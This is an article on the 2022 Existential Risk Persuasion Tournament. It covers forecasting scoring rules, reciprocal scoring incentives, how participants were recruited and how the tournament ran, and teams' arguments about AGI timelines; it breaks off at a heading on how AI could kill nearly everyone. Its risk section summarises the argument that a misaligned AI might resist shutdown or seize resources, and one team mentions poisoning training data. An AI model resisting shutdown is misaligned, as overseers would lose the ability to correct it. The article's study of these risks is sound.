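# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Its Failure to Bring Agreement on AI Risk

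## Forecasting tournaments and the AI risk dispute before 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a competition in forecasting threats to humanity. FRI recruited 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts, including specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), and paid them to make forecasts, debate and try to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, the experts still thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group had materially changed the other's views.

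### Tournaments and the Brier score

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) describes the typical form, in which contestants state a numerical probability for each of, say, 100 real-world events, and the scoring system favours the more accurate forecaster whatever the true probabilities were. Each question must be specific enough for a stranger to settle afterwards, such as whether Greece will leave the eurozone before 1 January rather than whether Greece will struggle. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as "level-playing-field competitions" that reveal which individuals, teams or algorithms forecast best on which topics.

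The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, define it as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by the end of the year. If it falls, f is 0.8 and she scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it survives, the correct answer was "no", to which she had given only 20%, and she scores 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Someone who answers 50% to everything collects 0.5 every time.

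The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she actually believes. The algebra is short. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, the score she should expect is

2 × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The term 2p(1 − p) depends only on her belief, so her report can't change it. The term 2(q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. If her belief is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.42. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises that to 0.50, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.60. Honesty is only guaranteed to give the best expected score, so a contestant who cares only about finishing first may still gain by gambling on extreme answers.

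The scoring rule has an obvious drawback for questions about human extinction because it cannot score a forecast until the outcome is known. It also barely separates forecasts of very low probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0002 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000002, even though their estimates differed tenfold.

### Superforecasters and the reach of their record

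Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, came to forecasting through frustration with public argument. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, a conversation published by the website Edge, he recalls asking for nearly three decades why the quality of debate is so low and why it often deteriorates as the stakes rise. The forum essay *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes one of his early studies, in which seasoned political experts had trouble beating random guesses about world events.

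In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the Wharton School launched the Good Judgment Project to find out whether some people predict better than others and whether training could improve their predictions. The project was one of five academic teams in a tournament funded until 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that the project drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on the sort of geopolitical and economic questions that American agencies ask their own analysts. In experiments within the tournament, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to test the effects of training, teamwork, and "tracking", which meant putting the strongest performers together.

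The Good Judgment Project won, and its selection procedure produced the superforecasters. Each of the four seasons lasted nine or ten months and contained more than 100 questions. Forecasters could revise their estimates at any time, and the project averaged their scores over the days a question stayed open, which rewarded them for being right early. Volunteers chose their own questions, so Atanasov and colleagues compared each score with those of other forecasters on the same question to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage by picking easy ones. At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% superforecasters and invited them to work in small teams with other superforecasters.

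With thousands of entrants, some people will reach the top 2% by luck, but their accuracy will tend to fall back towards the average the next season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that the superforecasters instead stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and many topics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters did better at inductive reasoning and pattern detection, were more open-minded, knew more about geopolitics, and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice and constant attention to the news.

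How forecasters revised their predictions may matter most for what came later. Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to re-enter their first answer or to make rare, large jumps. Frequent updating helps when predicting an election four months away, because new polls and scandals keep arriving. Forecasters have much less new information to use when the question is about the year 2100, and it is not clear how much the same skill helps there.

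The forecasting record covers only short periods. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that questions in the intelligence tournament had horizons of a few weeks to several months. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, speaks of accuracy over a year or two, on matters such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he also says that most evidence on how people should forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Extinction questions differ from the tested questions in subject and time horizon, and very probably in the size of the probability.

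### The dispute about AI

The argument that AI could destroy humanity assumes that developers will build systems more capable than people at most tasks. Such a system may be "misaligned", meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. It could then have reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, or to take resources that people need to live. People may already have given it control of critical systems because it runs them more efficiently. Sceptics reply that progress may stall if "scaling laws", the regular gains from larger models and more computing power, stop holding. They add that safety research is growing, that AI may itself help with it, and that governments can regulate. They also argue that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and the rest would defend themselves.

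The XPT's own teams wrote down these arguments in 2022, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, summarised them. Some depend on what people can observe within a few years, such as the pace of progress on standard tests. Others depend on how governments and companies would behave in circumstances with no close precedent, where a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, gives little help. Asteroid strikes could also end civilisation, but the geological record gives forecasters a common starting point.

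Anyone deciding whom to believe therefore had to choose between two kinds of credential, neither well suited to the question. Superforecasters had shown that they could turn scattered evidence into accurate probabilities, but few of them had worked on machine learning, and nobody had scored their forecasts over decades. Hadshar notes that there is only limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike those in the past. They had learned on questions where predicting continuity is usually right, so they might underrate a danger simply because it had never happened.

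The AI experts knew the technology, and many had thought about the risk for years, but knowing a subject is different from being able to predict it. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, note that one can identify an expert from a résumé, whereas a skilled forecaster is someone who has performed well where somebody rigorously tracked accuracy. Hardly anyone had tracked the accuracy of AI specialists' forecasts of social catastrophe. Tetlock's result about political experts gave some reason to doubt the AI experts' forecasts, but a poor record at predicting coups is weak evidence about how well an engineer can foresee the behaviour of machines. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the superforecasters may not know enough about the topic and the experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are higher than they are.

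Each group could therefore dismiss the other's forecasts. Experts could say that the superforecasters had not read the relevant work, and superforecasters could say that the experts had never had to confront their own forecasting errors. If these were the real reasons for the disagreement, discussion between the groups should have reduced it, because the experts could share what they had read and the superforecasters could challenge the experts' overconfidence.

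### What the organisers hoped to gain

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run a large tournament on existential risk. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that two things prompted it. First, many people were citing the personal estimates of the main threats to humanity that the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published in *The Precipice*, although one man could not be a specialist in every field he covered. Second, a number of people were saying that they had seen the COVID-19 pandemic coming. When Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of such risks and their precursors, they found single-topic studies, think-tank reports and a set of numbers that attendees had jotted down at a conference.

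The organisers first wanted a reference set of probabilities. Karger compares it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded economists' expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s. He argues that policy debates about AI already rest on beliefs about how large the danger is, but that participants seldom state them. Published forecasts would let readers say how far they disagree with them and why. The organisers also spent roughly six months on definitions so that participants would answer the same question, because earlier writing had used "AI risk" to mean anything from an annoyance to human extinction.

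Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out a longer list of ambitions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that "first-generation" tournaments tracked short-run events well but did little to reward good questions or illuminating explanations, which they say policymakers need more than a bare number. They propose clusters of early indicators for each distant outcome. For a scenario in which AI displaces large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040, experts had nominated warning signs that should each correlate strongly with the outcome but only weakly with one another, so that every sign adds information.

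The plan also takes up the objection that tournaments on existential risk are pointless because accuracy decays to chance so quickly over long horizons. Karger and colleagues partly accept the premise. They expect the most useful participants to be people who revise short-range beliefs quickly, and only rarely visionaries who see decades ahead, and they argue that even a planning horizon of one to five years could save a great many lives. This is a reasonable defence of such tournaments in general, but a weaker defence of forecasting extinction by 2100, the question on which the XPT's two groups would differ widely.

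The organisers planned to recruit both generalists and specialists because, as their plan put it, "No one knows who will prove most adept" at these tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hoped that participants would share knowledge, debate and try to persuade each other, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Certain theorems about ideally rational people gave some reason to expect that such an exchange would end in agreement. Even without agreement, the forecasts would be useful because researchers could later check whether the people who had been right about 2024 were also right about 2030 and 2050. This would directly test whether a track record like a superforecaster's predicts accuracy over decades.

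Tetlock founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) with Josh Rosenberg and several colleagues, and became its chief scientist. FRI announced its launch on 13 December 2022, six weeks after its best-known project, the XPT, had closed. The launch post, Tegan McCaslin's *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we’re hiring)* (2022), describes the earlier tournaments as a proof of concept and lists low-probability events and long-run or unobservable outcomes among the gaps that the science of forecasting still had to fill.

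One of those gaps was a practical obstacle to the tournament. Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, and without a score, forecasters have no financial reason to be careful or honest. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting one another's answers.

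## Reciprocal scoring and the tournament's payments

Even an organiser willing to wait until 2100 could not properly pay people for forecasts of human extinction, because the organiser could pay them only if humanity survived. In that case, a forecast of probability q would have a Brier score of 2q². This score is best when q = 0, so a contestant who cared only about the money would answer zero whatever she believed.

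In their 2022 design report, Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer. This rule separates small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. If an event happens, people who gave it 3% and 0.4% get similar Brier scores, 1.88 and 1.98, but logarithmic scores of −3.5 and −5.5. The logarithmic rule is useful for rare events that people live to see, but it still gives the organiser no way to pay forecasters based on whether extinction happens.

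Reciprocal scoring scores people's forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle in time, or at all, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

### How the method works

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other team's forecasts on the same question. Once both teams have answered, the organiser squares the difference between each forecaster's prediction and the other team's median, and pays more for smaller results. Using the median keeps a few extreme answers from shifting the target. Forecasters can learn their scores within days, even on a question about the next century.

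The rule gives a forecaster good reason to report what she expects the other team to say. Her expected penalty is

E[(r − m)²] = (r − E[m])² + Var(m)

and she controls only the first term, which is zero when r equals her expectation of the median. It is less obvious that she will also report what she believes about the world. John Maynard Keynes described the danger in 1936 with an imaginary beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose and so have no reason to pick the one they find prettiest.

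Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing their answer alone. The organiser can't reject the answers that took less effort because she doesn't know the right one.

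The proposed solution assumes that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They must also believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. Then they can match Anna only by working too. That belief is easy to accept for next month's vaccination figures, but much harder for AI risk, which people who had studied it for years still disagreed about.

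The paper also gives a mathematical version. Let θ be the unknown true answer. A forecaster spends effort e on research and gets an estimate θᵢ, which is correct on average and more precise the harder she works. She then chooses the forecast f that maximises

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where α measures how much she cares about the truth, π is the strength of the prize, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is what the effort costs her. In the corrected form that appears in the design report by Karger and colleagues, her best forecast is

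f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

This is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. If everyone's research is unbiased, her best guess about both is her own estimate θᵢ, and she reports it. A larger prize then leads to more effort and more accurate forecasts.

The result holds only if α is above zero. If nobody cared about the truth, the whole group could add ten points to every estimate, and no one would gain by reporting their original estimates instead. The result also fails when a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. If she thinks their average will differ from her own estimate by b, her best forecast shifts toward their average by πb/(α + π), which is almost all of b when she cares far more about the prize than the truth.

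Karger and colleagues concede that the method is not "knave-proof". Forecasters might adjust their answers because they think the other team is biased, or leave out a fact because they doubt that the other team knows it. They might also be lazy, or arrange their answers with a friend on the other team. Suggested defences include choosing people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, having judges assess the written reasons, keeping team membership anonymous, and using more than two teams.

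### Tests against ordinary scoring

Karger and colleagues tested whether the substitution reduces accuracy by running a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,479 people recruited through the survey site Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity they gave five values, from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed their answers or made illogical forecasts, which left 1,284.

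Everyone earned $5, and each condition offered five bonuses of $100. The bonuses went to the people whose forecasts were closest to reality in the Brier condition, and closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in the reciprocal condition. A control group entered a lottery instead. Another 17 participants, all superforecasters, competed under the ordinary accuracy rule.

| Condition | Participants | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five forecasts |
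|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are standardised so that zero is the lottery group's mean and lower numbers are better. On the central forecasts, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, reciprocal and Brier scoring did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). Brier scoring did slightly better when all five forecasts counted (p = 0.03). Both methods produced smaller errors than the lottery. People spent about as long on the survey under reciprocal scoring (a median of 44 minutes) as under Brier scoring (41 minutes), and the lottery group's median was 37 minutes.

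This is decent evidence that predicting a panel can motivate people about as well as predicting events. It is much weaker evidence about contested questions. The participants had a link to historical data for every item and little reason to think that superforecasters would misjudge the price of oil. They also read in the instructions that being accurate was the best way to match the panel. In the model's terms, b was close to zero, and the experiment did not test what happens when a forecaster thinks the panel is badly wrong.

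*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) describes how contests with only one or a few prizes tempt forecasters to gamble. With five bonus prizes for more than 400 people, both conditions created that temptation. The comparison between them is still fair, but neither shows how people behave when honesty is the best way to earn money.

A second study used the method on questions whose answers could never be checked. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters to estimate American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies, including a federal mask mandate and a $20 billion vaccine prize. The tournament lasted two weeks, and each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies similarly by estimated lives saved in 2020,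 with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' view that a three-week stay-at-home order was the most effective single policy, though their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasts of total deaths show more clearly that two teams can agree closely on which policies work best while their members share a large error about the size of the problem. The forecasters' median for American deaths in 2021, with no new policy, was about 110,000, and they typically put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021 the country had already reported almost 317,000.

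### What the XPT paid for

Before the tournament, the organisers promised participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on their engagement and accuracy. They asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, so someone who did the minimum and received the lowest payment would earn between $42 and $56 an hour. They also gave ten $2,000 prizes to people who filled in the application survey, with better odds for those who answered certain forecasting questions more accurately. This kind of lottery reduces the temptation to gamble because people can win without finishing first.

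Participants could earn rewards for accuracy on questions resolving by 2030, for predicting other people's forecasts on longer-term questions, and for persuading others. The accuracy rewards followed a conventional scoring rule, which gave participants the usual incentive to forecast honestly, but the wait for questions to resolve weakened it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, almost three years after the forecasts closed, and others will not resolve until 2030.

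In their design report, Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing". Whenever organisers ask for a forecast that they can't check for years, they also ask for a prediction of what other forecasters will say, which they can check almost at once. A participant gives two numbers for extinction by 2100, her own forecast and her prediction of the other group's median. Karger and colleagues expect people to find the pair redundant, but argue that the second number provides quick feedback that the first can't.

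At least one participant understood the payments differently. This superforecaster later recalled that the organisers had scored each long-run forecast by how closely it matched the median of other participants, leaving out those with whom the forecaster had interacted. If so, a participant's own estimate for 2100 affected her pay, but the better evidence is that it did not. The organisers later compared what participants believed with what they had expected others to believe, so they must have collected the two separately, and reciprocal scoring was meant to reward the predictions about others. Still, anyone who misunderstood the rule in the same way had a reason to move her stated belief towards the median.

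The rewards for persuasion went to participants whose written arguments influenced others. The design report had a stricter standard in mind. It defines the persuasiveness of a rationale, the written reasons for a forecast, as the average across its readers of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is a reader's forecast before seeing the rationale, Δ is the change afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a rationale moves a reader from 20% to 10%. If the event does not happen, the writer gains 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If it does happen, she loses 0.17 for having misled him. As the report puts it, "Rewards go to educators, not demagogues." For extinction by 2100, however, nobody knows y. Organisers can observe that a rationale moved its readers, but they cannot tell whether it moved them in the right direction.

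### What the payments rewarded

A participant might believe that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 but expect the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. She should enter 3% as her own estimate and 0.4% as her prediction of theirs. If the median is 0.4%, her error is zero. If she had assumed that they shared her view and predicted 3%, her squared error would have been 2.6² = 6.76, measured in percentage points. She is not penalized for entering 3% as her own estimate, but she would not have been penalized for entering 0.1% or 30% either.

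If the organisers had scored her own estimate by its distance from the median, she would have lost the 6.76 by answering honestly, and the most profitable answer would have been 0.4%. If she cared equally about the truth and the prize, the 2021 model implies that she would have written 1.7%, halfway between 0.4% and her real estimate. Published forecasts would then have understated how much people disagreed.

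The tournament scored questions that resolve by 2030 with an ordinary accuracy rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for entering her own estimate. If she gives an event a 3% chance and expects the superforecasters to give it 0.4%, she does best to enter 3%, unless their opinion makes her doubt her own.

The persuasion rewards gave her a reason to make the best case she could for her 3% forecast. If a superforecaster read it and moved from 0.4% to 1%, she would get any credit for the change, and he would earn nothing for listening.

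The tournament therefore paid no one to change their own mind about 2100. On questions resolving by 2030, a participant who accepted a good argument could expect a better accuracy score. On the long-run questions, participants could earn more by understanding opponents well enough to predict their forecasts, and by persuading them. But someone who moved from 3% to 1% because an opponent had convinced them earned no more than someone who had ignored the opponent. This arguably made the XPT a fairer test of persuasion than a tournament that paid for agreement, in which participants could have reported similar forecasts without changing their beliefs.

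Squared distance also gives little weight to rare events. Predicting 50% when the median is 40% produces a squared error of 100, about 15 times the error from predicting 3% when the median is 0.4%. Unless organisers rescale the errors, a participant who wants to maximise her pay should focus on questions with middling probabilities and leave the extinction questions until last.

### The groupthink objection

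Critics of reciprocal scoring, including some participants, worry that it rewards groupthink. A forecaster who must match a group's opinion gains nothing from evidence that the group does not have or would not accept. An engineer who has worked with AI systems for years might suspect that they are improving faster than published tests show. If she cannot explain or prove this, the other team won't take it into account, so her best prediction of their median will leave it out. Theory supports this concern. Karger and colleagues cite work by Waggoner and Chen on a similar game, in which two people earn more the closer their answers are. In equilibrium, those answers reflect the knowledge the two already share.

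After the COVID-19 study, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey, and 12 of them said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, though they put the average difference at only 15%. When asked about reasons for departing from their beliefs, seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four had suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but some forecasters chosen for their accuracy did describe the behaviour that critics expect.

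The designers reply that large teams make private information rare. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should assume that the other team knows about it and should use it in her own forecast.

The calculation works for an article, which one person can find and pass on to the rest. It works poorly for the engineer's suspicion, which colleagues can't look up and may not believe. The 50 people also aren't independent if they all read the same sources. In the extreme case, where either all of them find the article or none do, the chance that the team misses it goes back up to 90%.

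Reciprocal scoring addresses bias by using superforecasters as the target, since they have good records and others cannot easily guess their leanings. In their design report, Karger and colleagues call this "unknowability of priors" critical and say that the logic of the method breaks down if forecasters can substitute a stereotype of the other team for hard work. This condition was harder to meet in the XPT, because participants knew that one group consisted of superforecasters and the other of specialists, many of whom worked on existential risk, and could guess which would be more worried about AI.

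A variant that Karger and colleagues credit to Scoblic and colleagues fits the XPT better. Researchers identify the competing schools of thought on a subject, which for Scoblic and colleagues was American views of China, and forecasters predict what each school will say. A good score shows that a forecaster understands how a school reasons. It doesn't show that the school is right, but it doesn't need to as long as forecasters give their own beliefs separately.

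In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call predictions of other people's views a "silver-standard" measure. They acknowledge that teams may agree on a wrong answer because they share misconceptions, and say that such measures deserve trust only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. They still favor using them because they hold forecasters accountable. In his earliest tournaments, Tetlock had found that accuracy decayed fastest among experts committed to one big theory who were making five-year forecasts in their own fields, and he attributed this to the long wait for feedback. Karger and colleagues expect people to think more carefully if they will learn within days how well they predicted their peers, though in 2022 this was still a hypothesis.

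The XPT asked for participants' own estimates separately from their predictions of the other group's, which kept most of the pressure to conform away from their own estimates. The groupthink objection is therefore stronger against the 2021 method, in which a single number served as both belief and prediction, than against the XPT's figures for extinction. However, the separation also weakened the incentive to work on those estimates, because in the 2021 model organisers can reward effort on an unresolvable question only by paying people to match one another. Participants who researched a question to predict the other group may well have improved their own estimates too, but their payment did not depend on it. The care they took over their estimates for 2100 depended largely on their own motivation and the work the organisers set them.

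## The tournament from June to October 2022

### Who took part

The organisers looked for experts on artificial intelligence, biological threats, climate change and nuclear weapons. They wrote to people who had worked on these subjects in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says about 500 people applied.

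According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), two analysts then independently judged whether each applicant was an expert, based on publication record and work history, and a third settled any disagreement after a group discussion. Karger admits that the word "expert" has no good definition. FRI treats a participant as a "domain expert" only on questions in that person's own field, so a nuclear specialist's forecast of AI risk did not count towards the AI experts' median.

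FRI tried to recruit experts in rough proportion to the number of questions on each subject. AI had many questions, so AI specialists became the largest group. Hadshar reports forecasts from 30 of them on AI catastrophe and 29 on AI extinction. Only about ten of the 80 experts were nuclear experts, and the other 40 or so worked on biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger calls the whole group a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months on the project. The AI experts' median therefore describes the views of about 30 volunteers, and nobody knows how closely it matches the view of AI researchers in general.

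Finding superforecasters was easier because the Good Judgment Project had already identified them. The organisers approached many of them personally and posted on the forum where superforecasters arrange joint projects. Three told Karger that they would rather not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. In the end 89 joined, and 88 of them answered the two main AI questions.

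A grant paid for the tournament, and the organisers set aside part of it for accuracy bonuses due in 2024 and 2030. Because the funders worried about "information hazards", true information that could help someone do harm, FRI left the risks from engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament. It asked about them in a survey afterwards, which most participants answered, but there was no debate.

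### Four stages

In the first stage, participants entered their forecasts and reasons before seeing anyone else's. This gave FRI a record of what they believed before any discussion.

In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. An AI engineer might discuss forecasts with a nuclear specialist, but not yet with a superforecaster. Team members read each other's reasons, revised their forecasts and sometimes took on more questions.

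Superforecasters and experts first met in the third stage, when the organisers combined the teams and asked everyone to update their forecasts again. In the fourth stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and the reasons for them, and its members could revise their own one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

This order makes changes of mind easier to interpret. If a superforecaster lowered her estimate in the second stage, she could not have been responding to an expert teammate, because her team had no experts. Changes in the third stage are harder to explain, since they might come from the other group's arguments, news over the summer, or further thought. Everyone went through the same stages, so there was no comparison group to help separate these causes.

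Participants debated in writing on an online platform. One remembers a team of about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. The organisers did not require video calls or appoint anyone to help teammates find the source of a disagreement. They asked teammates to vote for the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. Karger estimates that participants wrote more than five million words, or roughly 30,000 each.

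Participants had to answer every question about the main risks and a random selection of the others. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted in a reader's comment on Hadshar's article, recalls that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Some people answered them all. At the required minimum of three hours a week, a participant would spend 36 to 48 hours in total. Including the reading and arguing in the three team stages, that allows about two and a half to three hours per question for someone answering 15, and well under an hour for someone answering the full set.

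### The 59 questions

The tournament had 59 questions, 45 of which Karger describes as shorter-run. The others mostly concerned the risks themselves. Participants estimated the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from AI, from nuclear weapons, and from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. They also estimated the total risk from all causes. FRI asked for this total directly instead of adding up the separate risks, so a participant's total may not equal the sum of their separate estimates.

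The shorter-run questions, some of which could stay open for decades, covered developments that might come before a disaster or make one more likely. Participants predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, and when an AI system would have written most of the text of three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help. They also predicted when a system would have a long list of advanced capabilities, and whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100.

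For AI extinction, FRI asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For AI catastrophe, it asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by each of those dates. Karger says a question of this kind came with about three pages of definitions.

The two thresholds are far apart. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, while extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors. If AI killed 7 billion people, that would be a catastrophe but not extinction. If AI systems permanently took control of the world without killing many people, that would count as neither.

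Both questions also combine the chance that dangerous AI will exist by a certain date with the chance that it will then kill people. Someone who thought advanced AI would be lethal but was a century away could enter the same low number as someone who expected it soon and thought it harmless. The tournament did not ask participants to estimate the risk assuming advanced AI had arrived, though FRI added a question of that type to the survey afterwards. During the tournament, participants could learn the reasoning behind a low forecast mainly from the written arguments.

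### How the teams recorded their arguments

Each team's joint rationale covered its members' arguments for both higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar quotes nine teams on AI, which FRI numbered 336 to 344. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger warns that any such summary is filtered through the people who made it, in this case research assistants and analysts working through an enormous amount of text.

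When an argument and the reply to it came from the same team, the people who held the two views had probably read each other's arguments, but people on different teams may have done so only in the fourth stage, if at all.

Karger followed the conversations as they happened and saw that some made no progress. An expert would say she based her forecast on Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither would have much to add. Other exchanges went better because one person pointed out a specific fact the other had overlooked, and the other agreed to change their forecast.

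### Whether advanced AI would arrive in time

Most scenarios the teams discussed depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace people in almost any mental work. Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that enthusiasts had been predicting AGI for a long time. Team 336 thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bold claims had not worked out, and team 340 wrote that AI experts had erred towards "extreme optimism". Two members of team 342 wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, because he was extremely confident and had made wrong predictions.

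Other forecasters answered that recent predictions had erred in the opposite direction. Team 344 cited a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on most of the standard tests for 2022. A member of the team listed four recent systems, including one that wrote computer programs and one that made pictures from text. This person thought most researchers ten years earlier would have given any of those abilities a very low chance of appearing by 2022.

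Both sides had real examples, since people had predicted AGI too early and progress on particular tests too late, and these mistakes are compatible. Team 343 wrote that specialised AI had advanced much faster than many experts expected, but that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI." The argument about track records had become one about whether better specialised systems were a step towards general ones.

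In the dispute about scaling, forecasters who expected slow progress said that larger models, more data and more computing power would not be enough. Team 342 reported the view that deep learning, the method behind almost all recent systems, has fundamental limits that no easy improvement will remove. Team 340 thought that AGI would need at least one new scientific paradigm and probably several, and that nobody can say when a breakthrough will come. But a breakthrough that nobody can predict might also come early, which weakens this argument for a low forecast.

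The best reply concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Some members of team 343 noted that it could do simple arithmetic, although no one had programmed it to and its smaller predecessor could not. They argued that if greater size had already produced new abilities, it should keep producing them, up to general intelligence. With this example they answered the claim that larger models only do the same things slightly better, but a sceptic could accept it and still expect new abilities to stop appearing before general intelligence.

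Some forecasters tried to estimate how much progress was needed before AI could contribute enough to AI research to start a feedback loop. A member of team 338 guessed that computing power would have to grow by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000 to a quadrillion), or algorithms improve by an equivalent amount. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, so people who accepted the guess could still disagree widely about whether the loop would begin by 2050 or by 2100.

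McCluskey remembers one technical answer that changed a teammate's mind about timing. The teammate thought it a great mystery how a machine could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the teammate began to think the problem might have a solution. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other, similar doubts that never came up. McCluskey guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

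Team 341 expected attackers to slow the development of AGI and at times reverse it. It thought hostile governments, protesters and criminals might sabotage server farms or "poison" the training data by planting false examples so that a system learns the wrong thing. Apparently nobody replied to this argument, since Hadshar quotes no response. People who expected fast progress could have answered that developers have strong reasons to defend their systems, or that attacks had done little to slow the field so far.

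### How AI could kill nearly everyone

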